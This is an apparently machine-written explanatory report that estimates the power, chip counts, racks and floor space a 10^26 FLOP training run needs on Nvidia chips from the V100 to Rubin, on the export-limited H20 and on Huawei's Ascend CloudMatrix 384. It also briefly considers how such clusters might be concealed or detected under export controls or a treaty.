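# How much larger AI training clusters become on older Nvidia or Chinese-made chips, and whether that makes them easier to find

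## What determines the size of a training cluster?

A training cluster is a set of specialised processors, usually many thousands, that work together to produce one AI model. Its size depends on how much arithmetic the model needs, how soon the developer wants it finished, and how good the processors are. Because the United States restricts who may buy the best processors, a company in China may have to train on older Nvidia chips, versions that Nvidia weakened to satisfy the export rules, or Chinese designs such as Huawei's Ascend. All of these deliver less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest systems, so the same training run needs more power and more equipment. The increase is mostly straightforward to calculate. Whether it makes a hidden cluster easier to find depends on who is hiding what, and is harder to determine.

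### Chips, arithmetic and electricity

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own chips. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Huawei's Ascend series made up roughly 6% of chips that year.

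A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Chip speeds are given in TFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP per second) and rack speeds in PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP per second).

A chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 eight and FP4 four. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed if the chip supports the shorter format. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which a chip reaches only if it can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Ordinary training does not allow this, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts only the advertised non-sparse, or dense, speed. From here on, "rated speed" means the advertised dense speed.

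Chips run well below their rated speed during training because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into training. It ranged from 17% to 55% in the training runs that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* draws on, including about 34% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Analysts compare sites that hold different chips by converting their computing capacity into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, or about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Because the measure covers only rated speed, two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents can draw quite different amounts of power and complete different amounts of training in a month.

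A power figure in watts may refer to the chip, the server, all the computing equipment or the entire building. Epoch AI has estimated how these figures differ for Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load. Processors, internal links and storage inside the server multiply the chip's own power by 1.53. Network switches and management machines outside the server add another 14%, which gives the IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply that by about 1.4, which gives the facility power. A chip that draws 1,200 watts on its own therefore accounts for about 2,900 watts at the facility's grid connection. The ratio of facility power to IT power varies most between sites. Epoch AI, which tracks 96 large AI data centers from satellite images and permits, puts facility power 20–50% above IT power.

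### Export controls and the people they affect

The United States restricts China's access to AI chips at several points in the supply chain. Since October 2022 it has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. The United States and several allies also control the parts and machines China would need to make such chips itself. These include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive component of an AI chip. They also include chipmaking equipment, above all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Epoch AI explains that Huawei makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because of these upstream controls.

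Three kinds of operator can end up with a cluster shaped by these rules, and it is easy to run them together.

Most owners of Ascend clusters are firms that lawfully use the chips they can get. Huawei, for example, is not hiding its own data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from the company's own disclosures, that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

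Buyers of smuggled chips mainly need to hide the purchase. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of the country's total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. The buildings that house these chips need not be secret, and they are probably smaller than they would otherwise be. People smuggle chips because they are better than the ones sold legally, and better chips make a cluster more compact.

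Another kind of operator hides a training run because an agreement forbids it, for instance a state that has signed a treaty capping the size of runs. This operator is hypothetical, and it is the only one that must hide the building itself. Epoch AI says in a note to its work on decentralised training that splitting a run over a thousand or more very small sites would bring little advantage, "except perhaps for concealing them". Such an operator might well use smuggled chips or lawfully bought Ascends, so an observer cannot tell from the type of chip which kind of operator is running a cluster.

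### Two formulas and a ratio

The number of chips follows from the size of the run:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

The bracket is the useful work one chip gets through in the time allowed. Power then follows from the number of chips:

IT power = chips × watts per chip, including the chip's share of the server and the network

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a longer version of the second formula for its database of computing clusters. The longer version multiplies the chip's thermal design power (roughly the most heat the chip gives off under sustained load) by the number of chips, an allowance for the rest of the system (1.82 for Nvidia's H100 servers) and the ratio of facility power to IT power. The short version includes the system allowance in the watts per chip and leaves out cooling.

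Substituting the first formula into the second and rearranging gives

IT power = (training FLOP ÷ seconds) ÷ (useful FLOP/s per watt)

where useful FLOP/s per watt is the rated speed times the utilisation, divided by the watts. The first bracket describes the run and the second describes the hardware. If two systems do the same run in the same time, the first bracket cancels:

power of A ÷ power of B = useful FLOP/s per watt of B ÷ useful FLOP/s per watt of A

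A system that does half as much useful work per watt needs twice the power. If two systems reach the same utilisation, their rated speeds and power draws are enough to calculate the ratio of their power needs. Otherwise, that ratio must also be adjusted for the difference in utilisation. For example, if system A has half the rated efficiency of system B and reaches 25% utilisation where B reaches 35%, A needs 2 × 35 ÷ 25 = 2.8 times as much power.

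The number of chips needed for a training run depends on the speed of each chip, not its power draw. If a chip has a third of the speed and a third of the power draw of another, the same run needs three times as many chips but no extra electricity. The cluster still needs more racks, cables and floor space, so its size can increase by different amounts in megawatts and in square metres.

Two American sites illustrate the power rule. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 MW of IT power, and that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,112,000 on 946 MW. New Carlisle therefore uses about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 850. Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, while xAI mainly uses Nvidia's. At equal utilisation, the same training run would need about one and a half times as much power at New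 Carlisle as at Colossus 2, a difference that export controls did not cause.

### The reference run

The later comparisons use the example of a 10^26 FLOP training run finished in 100 days at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI notes that 100 days is in line with the training of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok 3. The utilisation is close to the estimate for GPT-4.

The hardware is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia lists its BF16 performance as 360 PFLOP/s with sparsity, which is twice the dense figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which reports an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 180 PFLOP/s dense and a power draw of 145 kilowatts (kW) for the whole rack.

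One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs 1.16 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s. Dividing by 0.35 gives a rated speed of 3.31 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 33,000 H100-equivalents. That takes 184 racks rated at 180 PFLOP/s each, which hold about 13,200 GPUs in total. The racks draw 145 kW each, or 27 MW of IT power altogether. The facility needs about 37 MW after applying Epoch AI's peak factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses.

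The 145 kW per rack is probably the least certain of these inputs. Epoch AI also gets 145 kW, by adding 10% for other IT equipment to the rack's nominal 132 kW. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* now gives 1.87 kW per GPU including a share of the cooling, or about 135 kW per rack. Epoch AI's overhead factors, applied to a 1,200-watt chip, give about 151 kW. Across that range, the reference run needs 25 to 28 MW, a difference that matters little compared with the differences between chip types. As a rough check against a real site, the run would draw 28 MW at Colossus 2, based on its 850 watts per H100-equivalent.

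Every later comparison starts from this baseline of 184 racks, 13,200 GPUs and 27 MW. The assumptions about the run itself matter far more than the rack's exact power draw, as changing them one at a time makes plain:

| Change to the reference run | Racks | GPUs | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 13,200 | 27 MW |
| Utilisation of 17% | 378 | 27,200 | 55 MW |
| Utilisation of 55% | 117 | 8,400 | 17 MW |
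| FP8 instead of BF16, same utilisation | 92 | 6,600 | 13 MW |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 92 | 6,600 | 13 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^26 | 1,837 | 132,000 | 266 MW |

The FP8 row is the reason to fix the precision before comparing chips. BF16 is the fairer choice because Nvidia's A100, from 2020, supports it but not FP8. However, a developer whose chips support FP8 can train in it and get up to twice the performance that a BF16 comparison shows.

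In the 200-day row, the longer run halves the number of racks and the power draw, but at full load it still uses about 64 gigawatt-hours. An operator with inefficient chips and plenty of time can therefore build a cluster no larger than the baseline if it accepts a later model. That delay is a serious disadvantage for a commercial developer in a race, but a party mainly concerned with staying below a detection threshold might tolerate it.

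### How the largest runs compare

The reference run is well below today's frontier. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 calculations to train, according to a New York Times figure that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). Those GPUs were from the same Grace Blackwell family as the baseline rack. Under the reference assumptions, the formula gives 132,000 GPUs for a run of that size. This rough agreement is encouraging, but neither report gives the run's duration, precision or utilisation, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

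*My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, does the same calculation in reverse for two other frontier models of 2026, going from cluster size to training compute. It assumes that about 200,000 H100s, drawing 300 MW, ran in FP8 for three months at 40% utilisation, and arrives at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A copy of Epoch AI's data summary saved in September still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so it may not have included the newest models. According to the summary, the training compute of frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months.

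The size of the training run does not change the ratio between two systems. If one chip needs twice the power of another for a run of 10^26 FLOP, it also needs twice the power at 10^27, as long as utilisation does not fall in the larger cluster. The absolute difference grows with the run. Doubling the power of the reference run adds 27 MW of IT load, while doubling it for a run ten times as large adds 266 MW, about a quarter of the IT power of the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks.

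## How much larger is the cluster with older or export-compliant Nvidia chips?

At 16-bit precision, the reference run needs about 1.8 times as much server power on H100s as on GB200 racks, 3.6 times as much on A100s, and roughly seven to nine times as much on H20s. The number of racks grows even more, from 184 with GB200s to about 3,300 with A100s and 7,000 with H20s. The H100 and A100 need more power because they are older designs. The H20 is newer than the H100, but Nvidia deliberately slowed it down to satisfy the export rules.

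### Seven Nvidia chips compared

The comparison uses server power: the maximum draw of a server or integrated rack, without the wider network and without cooling for the building.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Chip power (W) | TFLOP/s per chip watt | Server power per chip (W) | Chips per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | 640 | 32 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 810 | 32 |
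| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 | 1,275 | 32 |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 400 | 0.37 | 730–975 | 32 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 1,790 | 32 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 1,830 | 72 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1.74 | 3,150 | 72 |

In the Epoch AI newsletter *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) list the speed and power of the V100, A100, H100 and B200. Their A100 figures match Nvidia's datasheet, and their H100 figures match once the sparse speeds in Nvidia's datasheet are halved. The V100 speed is for FP16, an older 16-bit format, because Nvidia's chips didn't support BF16 until the A100.

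Nvidia gives a maximum power of 6.5 kW for its eight-chip A100 server (NVIDIA (2020)), 10.2 kW for the H100 version in NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, and about 14.3 kW for the NVIDIA DGX B200. The V100 figure comes from the hardware review site ServeTheHome, which measured a peak of 5.1 kW on an eight-chip server. The GB200 figure is the rack's nominal 132 kW divided by its 72 GPUs. For Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia gives 227 kW per rack at the highest power setting, and the chip's 2,300 watts comes from a press report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

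The H20's server power is an estimate. Multiplying the chip's 400 watts by 1.82, Epoch AI's multiplier for H100 servers, gives about 730 watts per chip. But an H20 server needs much the same processors and network cards as an H100 server, and their power draw doesn't fall with the chip's. If everything outside the chip draws as much as in an H100 server, the total is 975 watts per chip. The A100 server, which also holds 400-watt chips, falls between these two estimates at 810 watts per chip.

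The reference run requires a combined rated speed of 3.31 × 10^19 FLOP/s. For the A100, dividing by 312 TFLOP/s gives 106,000 chips. These fill 13,250 servers, which draw 86 MW at 6.5 kW each. The same steps for the other chips give:

| Chip | Chips needed | Server power | Power relative to GB200 | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 265,000 | 169 MW | 7.0 | 8,270 |
| A100 | 106,000 | 86 MW | 3.6 | 3,310 |
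| H100 | 33,400 | 43 MW | 1.8 | 1,045 |
| H20 | 223,000 | 163–218 MW | 6.7–9.0 | 6,980 |
| B200 | 14,700 | 26 MW | 1.1 | 460 |
| GB200 | 13,200 | 24 MW | 1.0 | 184 |
| Rubin | 8,270 | 26 MW | 1.1 | 115 |

The GB200 figure here is 24 MW, not the baseline's 27 MW, because the baseline adds 10% for equipment outside the rack. Adding the same 10% to the other chips would bring the H100 to 47 MW and the A100 to 95 MW, and leave the ratios unchanged. The 10% allowance is reasonable, since in NVIDIA's plan for a cluster of 127 H100 servers, the servers account for about 90% of peak power, and switches, storage and management machines account for the rest. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the GB200 likewise allots 1.2 MW to a unit of eight racks, or 150 kW per rack including the supporting equipment.

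Maximum ratings probably overstate the power some older servers draw. In ServeTheHome's *Inspur NF5488A5 8x NVIDIA A100 HGX Platform Review*, an eight-chip A100 server from another manufacturer reached only 5.2 kW, which would bring the A100 cluster down to 69 MW. The GB200 rack may also draw less than its rating, since Lockwood puts it at around 120 kW in technical notes on the B200. Nvidia says its H100 servers run at or near peak continuously on AI work, so I don't expect the H100 figure to fall much.

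Pilz and colleagues found that the computation per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because operators adopted newer chips. Compounded back from 2024, that rate implies a power penalty of 1.8 for a chip from 2022, 3.2 for one from 2020 and 7.8 for one from 2017, close to the table's 1.8, 3.6 and 7.0. The H20 is an exception. It dates from 2024, so the trend implies no penalty, but its penalty is about the same as the V100's or higher.

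Rubin does not continue the trend at 16 bits. Its chips are 1.6 times as fast as the GB200's, but a full rack at its highest power setting draws 1.7 times as much power. Operators can run it more efficiently. Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kW per chip. At that rate, the reference run would need about 21 MW. That design relies on power-management software, and Nvidia notes that training leaves less room for such savings than inference (running finished models).

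All these ratios assume equal utilisation, so they may overstate the newest hardware's advantage. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, warn that comparing the H100 with the GB200 is less simple than Nvidia suggests, partly because the GB200 is unreliable. A cluster that often stops for repairs needs extra chips to finish on time.

### How the export rules shaped the H20

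The US export rules of October 2023 measure a chip in two ways. Total processing performance is the rated speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits, and performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H20's total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. Its performance density is 2.9, just below a threshold of 3.2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives a density of 19.4 for the H100.

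Neither measure counts memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed this out when it argued for stopping H20 sales. Nvidia could therefore reduce the chip's arithmetic speed while keeping its other capabilities. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. It also keeps the H100's fast links to neighbouring chips.

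The H20 uses power inefficiently for training. It has 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100 but uses only 43% less power, probably because its memory and links still need power. Per watt of chip power, it does about a quarter of the H100's arithmetic and a sixth of the B200's. It also does slightly less per watt than the V100, which came out seven years earlier.

Nvidia's earlier chips for China show how much the size of an export-compliant cluster depends on the wording of the rule. The 2022 version restricted chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links but the same 16-bit arithmetic speed. A cluster of H800s needs about as many chips and as much power as one built with H100s, as long as the slower links don't reduce utilisation. The Institute for Progress notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048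 H800s in under two months. Nvidia introduced the H20 only after the 2023 rules ended H800 sales. An export-compliant cluster could be nearly as compact as an ordinary H100 cluster in early 2023, but a year later it could need about four times as much power as the H100 cluster.

The H20 is a good chip for inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them. The H20 can do 37 operations for every byte it reads, and the H100 about 295, so much of the H100's arithmetic capacity goes unused during inference. According to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), one of the new China-specific chips outperforms the H100 by more than 20% in language-model inference. Arithmetic speed matters far more in training,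 because the chip processes many tokens together and reuses each parameter it reads.

The H20's fast memory might also raise its utilisation in training, since its slow arithmetic units should spend less time waiting for data. The Institute for Progress estimated that 2,700 H20s would take four to nine months to train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which needed 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming a utilisation of 40–90%. It thought the true minimum was probably much closer to nine months, which corresponds to the low end of that utilisation range. On H20s at 40% utilisation, the reference run needs 142–191 MW of server power. Even at 90%, it would need 63–85 MW, about three times as much as on GB200s at 35%.

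### Lower precision widens the gap

The 16-bit comparison favours the older chips, because the A100 has no FP8 mode and the H100 and H20 have FP8 but not FP4.

Training in FP8 halves the GB200's power requirement to 12 MW, since NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists a dense FP8 speed of 360 PFLOP/s per rack. The A100 does not support FP8, so its requirement stays at 86 MW and its penalty relative to the GB200 doubles from 3.6 to 7.1. The H100's penalty remains 1.8 because FP8 halves its requirement too.

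| Server power at 35% utilisation | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 86 MW | no support | no support |
| H100 | 43 MW | 21 MW | no support |
| H20 | 163–218 MW | 81–109 MW | no support |
| GB200 | 24 MW | 12 MW | 6 MW |
| Rubin | 26 MW | 6 MW | 3 MW |

Rubin's advantage over the GB200 is larger in the shorter number formats. SemiAnalysis calculates that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in FP8 and FP4, but 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. An A100 cluster would need about 14 times as much power as a Rubin cluster training in FP8.

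The FP8 column is realistic for current training, though developers usually keep some sensitive steps at higher precision, so they save less than the full factor of two. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit training between 2019 and 2025. The FP4 column is more speculative. In the technical blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11 (2026) expects Rubin to run most unmodified workloads only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the GB300, the GB200's successor. He or she attributes the claimed 3.5-fold gain in training to software that Nvidia has optimised for its own 4-bit format.

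Nvidia projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Each Rubin chip accounts for 1.7 times as much server power, so the Rubin cluster would still need about 43% as much power as the GB200 cluster.

### Why racks multiply faster than megawatts

The A100 cluster draws 3.6 times as much power as the GB200 cluster but fills 18 times as many racks, because each of its racks draws about a fifth as much power. A rack of four A100 servers draws 26 kW, while a GB200 rack draws 132 kW.

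A rack can only hold as much equipment as its power supply and cooling can support. The GB200's liquid cooling removes far more heat than air cooling does. According to Nvidia's planning guide for the H100, a site short of cooling must spread its servers over more racks, which takes more floor space. A block of 32 H100 servers draws 326 kW whether it fills eight racks or 32.

Some of the extra racks are due to the building rather than the chip. The rack counts above assume four eight-chip servers per rack, Nvidia's preferred layout for the H100. But Nvidia calls two the practical maximum in an air-cooled data center without a special high-density design, and at two per rack the H100 cluster doubles to about 2,090 racks. Newer chips also need more racks in such a building. If each rack can supply only 20 kW, it can power just one 14.3 kW B200 server, and the B200 cluster needs about 1,840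 racks, nearly as many as the H100 cluster. The GB200 also comes in a version that spreads its 72 chips over two racks, which Lockwood says exists for sites that cannot support 120 kW in one.

The servers also need supporting racks for switches, storage and management machines. Nvidia's H100 design adds two of these racks for every 32 servers, or about 260 for the H100 cluster. At the same ratio, the H20 cluster would need about 1,750.

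The Institute for Progress has sketched a layout for 2,700 H20s that fits 85 racks, in two rows with aisles between them, into about 200 square metres. At that density, the racks for the reference run would cover roughly 440 square metres with GB200s, 2,500 with H100s, 7,900 with A100s and 16,700 with H20s. The space needed for transformers and outdoor cooling equipment depends mainly on how much power the cluster uses, so the whole site would grow proportionally less than the computer hall.

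A square, single-storey hall for the H20 cluster would measure about 130 metres on each side. Nvidia's H100 design limits each cable in its main network to 50 metres, so the operator would have to stack the racks on several floors or use a network built for longer distances.

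## How much larger is it with Huawei Ascend and other Chinese chips?

The reference run needs about 62 MW of IT power and about 1,760 racks on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. That is 2.3 times the power and nearly ten times the number of racks it needs with GB200s. The Ascend cluster uses more power than an H100 cluster (47 MW with a similar allowance for the network) but less than an A100 cluster (95 MW). It needs only a quarter to a third as much power as an H20 cluster, so a Chinese developer who wants a compact training cluster is better off with Huawei's chip than with the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market.

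Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, probably doesn't reduce the cluster's power demand. By Huawei's own specifications, it needs more power than the CloudMatrix for 16-bit training. Its main advantage is that it can also train in FP8, which the 910C cannot do.

### The Ascend 910B, 910C and 950

Each Ascend chip combines one or two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory in the same package.

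| Chip | Compute dies | Memory | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | FP8 speed (TFLOP/s) | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 1 | 64 GB | about 390 (estimate) | no support | about 400 W (estimate) |
| 910C | 2 of 665 mm² | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | 750–800 | no support | 740–820 W (estimate) |
| 950PR | 2 of 400 mm² | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | about 500 | 1,000 | 600 W |
| 950DT | 2 of 400 mm² | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | about 500 | 1,000 | at least 600 W (estimate) |

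The 910C is roughly two 910Bs in one package. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems, lists 64 GB of memory for each 910C die, the same as for a whole 910B. The 910B estimates in the table are half the 910C's figures. A cluster of 910Bs would therefore need about 85,000 chips for the reference run, twice as many as with 910Cs, but would draw roughly the same power.

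Sources differ by less than 7% on the 910C's speed, which matters little here. SemiAnalysis uses 780 TFLOP/s, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives up to 800. Huawei's engineers imply a lower figure in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They report 6,688 tokens per second per chip and 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOP/s, which works out at about 1,500 TFLOP/s in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. If 16-bit arithmetic runs at half that rate, the chip manages about 750.

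Both 910 chips use a 7-nanometre process, the same manufacturing generation as Nvidia's A100. Huawei designed them in China, but *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made most of their dies and supplied them through an intermediary despite US sanctions. It also reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, can make the dies, and that much of the memory came from Samsung.

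The 950 depends much more on SMIC, which probably explains why Huawei made its dies smaller. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137 mm² smartphone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. By the same formula, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, and about 35% of dies the size of the 950's. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but at this defect rate the smaller die roughly doubles the working silicon from each wafer.

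The 950's drawback is that it is slower than the 910C. It has 800 mm² of compute silicon against the 910C's 1,330 mm², or 60% as much, and in Huawei's current SuperPoD it runs at 486 TFLOP/s, or 62% of the 910C's speed. The smaller area accounts for nearly all of the difference. SMIC's newer process, N+3, evidently did little to raise the 16-bit speed per square millimetre. Part of the reason may be that Huawei used some of the die for circuits that make the chip easier to program, a choice Epoch AI describes in a note.

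Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100 because it compares the chips' dense FP8 speeds, 1,000 TFLOP/s for the 950 and 1,979 for the H100. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's instead and rates it at about 0.79 of an H100. By these ratings, the 950, Huawei's flagship chip of 2026, is slower than the 910C, its flagship of 2025.

The two versions of the 950 share the same compute dies but differ in their memory. The 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory, which Epoch AI thinks resembles ordinary low-power DRAM more than HBM. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the senior Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) said the 950PR was meant for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. He said the 950DT, which has two and a half times the memory bandwidth, was meant for training and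 for generating answers. An operator could still train on the 950PR, and the formula would give the same number of chips, but the slower memory would probably reduce utilisation.

### Inside the CloudMatrix 384

The CloudMatrix 384 has 384 chips in 12 racks, plus four racks that hold only network switches. Each compute rack holds four servers of eight chips. The chips have a combined rated speed of about 300 PFLOP/s, compared with 180 for a GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole system draws 559 kW.

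Huawei built such a large system to make up for weaker chips. Each 910C is about a third as fast as a GB200 GPU, but Patel and colleagues write that having five times as many chips more than offsets the difference. For this to work in training, the chips must exchange data almost as if they were in one server. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one.

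The network has two levels of switches. Each server contains seven switch chips, for a total of 336. The four switch racks hold 112 more, divided into seven groups of 16. Each switch chip in a server connects to all 16 switches in its group, so every server has enough outgoing capacity for all its chips to send data at full speed at once.

These connections run between racks, which is too far for copper cables at this speed, so Huawei uses optical fibre. Every fibre needs a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. The system contains 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. The GB200 rack doesn't need most of this equipment because its 72 GPUs sit close enough together for copper.

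Reports differ on the transceivers' speed. Tom's Hardware gives 800 gigabits per second, while Patel and colleagues and heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* give 400. The lower figure fits the rest of the design. According to SemiAnalysis, each chip has 2,800 gigabits per second of bandwidth within the system, which equals seven 400-gigabit connections. With a transceiver at each end, that makes 14 per chip, the number also given in the subtitle of the SemiAnalysis article. The other four per chip presumably serve the separate network that links one CloudMatrix to the next.

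In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, which would have joined 256 H100s with optical links. It never put the system into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had a stronger reason to accept these drawbacks, since it could not buy or make a faster chip.

### How much of the power penalty comes from the network?

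Most of the penalty comes from the chip. The 559 kW figure covers the whole system, so we can only estimate the split between chip and network, but the design limits how much the network could plausibly contribute.

The 910C itself draws about 740–820 watts, if the equipment around it, excluding optical transceivers, adds the same proportion of power as in Nvidia's rack. The CloudMatrix draws 1,456 watts per chip (559 kW ÷ 384). It has 18 optical transceivers per chip, and transceivers of this speed typically draw 4–12 watts each, or 72–216 watts in total. That leaves 1,240–1,384 watts for the chip and everything else. The GB200 baseline draws about 2,010 watts per chip, which is 1.68 times the 1,200 watts drawn by the chip itself. Dividing the CloudMatrix remainder by 1.68 gives the estimate for the 910C.

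At that power the 910C delivers 0.95–1.06 TFLOP/s per watt, better than the A100's 0.78 and worse than the H100's 1.41, as one might expect from a recent chip on a 7-nanometre process. The GB200 delivers 2.08, so the 910C chip alone needs about 2.0 to 2.2 times as much power for the same performance. The optics multiply this by 1.05 to 1.17, which brings the total to 2.3.

The switches are the weakest part of this estimate. The system has 448 switch chips, and their power could be well above the proportion assumed here. If each one draws 200 watts more than assumed, and the transceivers are at the top of their range, the chip accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the network for 1.45. To explain the entire penalty, the network would have to draw about 317 kW more than Nvidia's does for the same computing capacity, which is well over half of the system's power and seems very unlikely.

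The network has a larger effect on floor space. A quarter of the racks hold only switches, and removing them would cut the reference cluster from about 1,760 racks to 1,320. That is still seven times the baseline, because each compute rack holds 32 fairly slow chips, while an Nvidia rack holds 72 fast ones.

### Why the penalty appears as 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6

SemiAnalysis's estimate of the power penalty per FLOP is 2.6 in the subtitle of Patel and colleagues' article, 2.5 in the text, and 2.3 in the comparison table that Tom's Hardware published from the same analysis.

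The versions probably use different power figures for Nvidia's rack. All of them can start from the same speeds, 300 and 180 PFLOP/s, a ratio of 1.67. The table divides 559 kW by 145 kW to get a power ratio of 3.9, and 3.9 ÷ 1.67 is 2.3. The text gives a power ratio of 4.1, and 4.1 ÷ 1.67 is 2.5. The power penalties relative to memory are 1.9 and 1.2 in the text but 1.8 and 1.1 in the table. The penalties for speed and memory all differ by a similar proportion, as they would if the power figure had changed and the performance figures had not.

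If Huawei's CloudMatrix draws 559 kW in each version, a ratio of 4.1 implies about 136 kW for the GB200 rack, close to SemiAnalysis's current figure of about 135 kW. A penalty of 2.6 would require the rack to draw roughly 129 kW, slightly below its nominal 132 kW. But the CloudMatrix figure may have changed instead. If the GB200 rack draws 145 kW, a ratio of 4.1 would put the CloudMatrix at about 595 kW.

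The difference has little effect on the size of the Ascend cluster. If Nvidia's rack draws less than the baseline assumes, the Ascend cluster still needs 62 MW, and the baseline shrinks from 27 MW to about 25 MW. If Huawei's system draws more, the Ascend cluster grows to about 66 MW. The calculations use a ratio of 2.3 because it matches the baseline's 145 kW per rack.

### The reference run on CloudMatrix systems

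Matching the reference run's 3.31 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 110 CloudMatrix systems at 300 PFLOP/s each. Together they would contain 42,300 Ascend chips in 1,760 racks, draw 62 MW, and use about 760,000 optical transceivers.

This order is large but not extraordinary, since Xu reported that Huawei had already deployed more than 300 of these systems to over 20 customers by September 2025.

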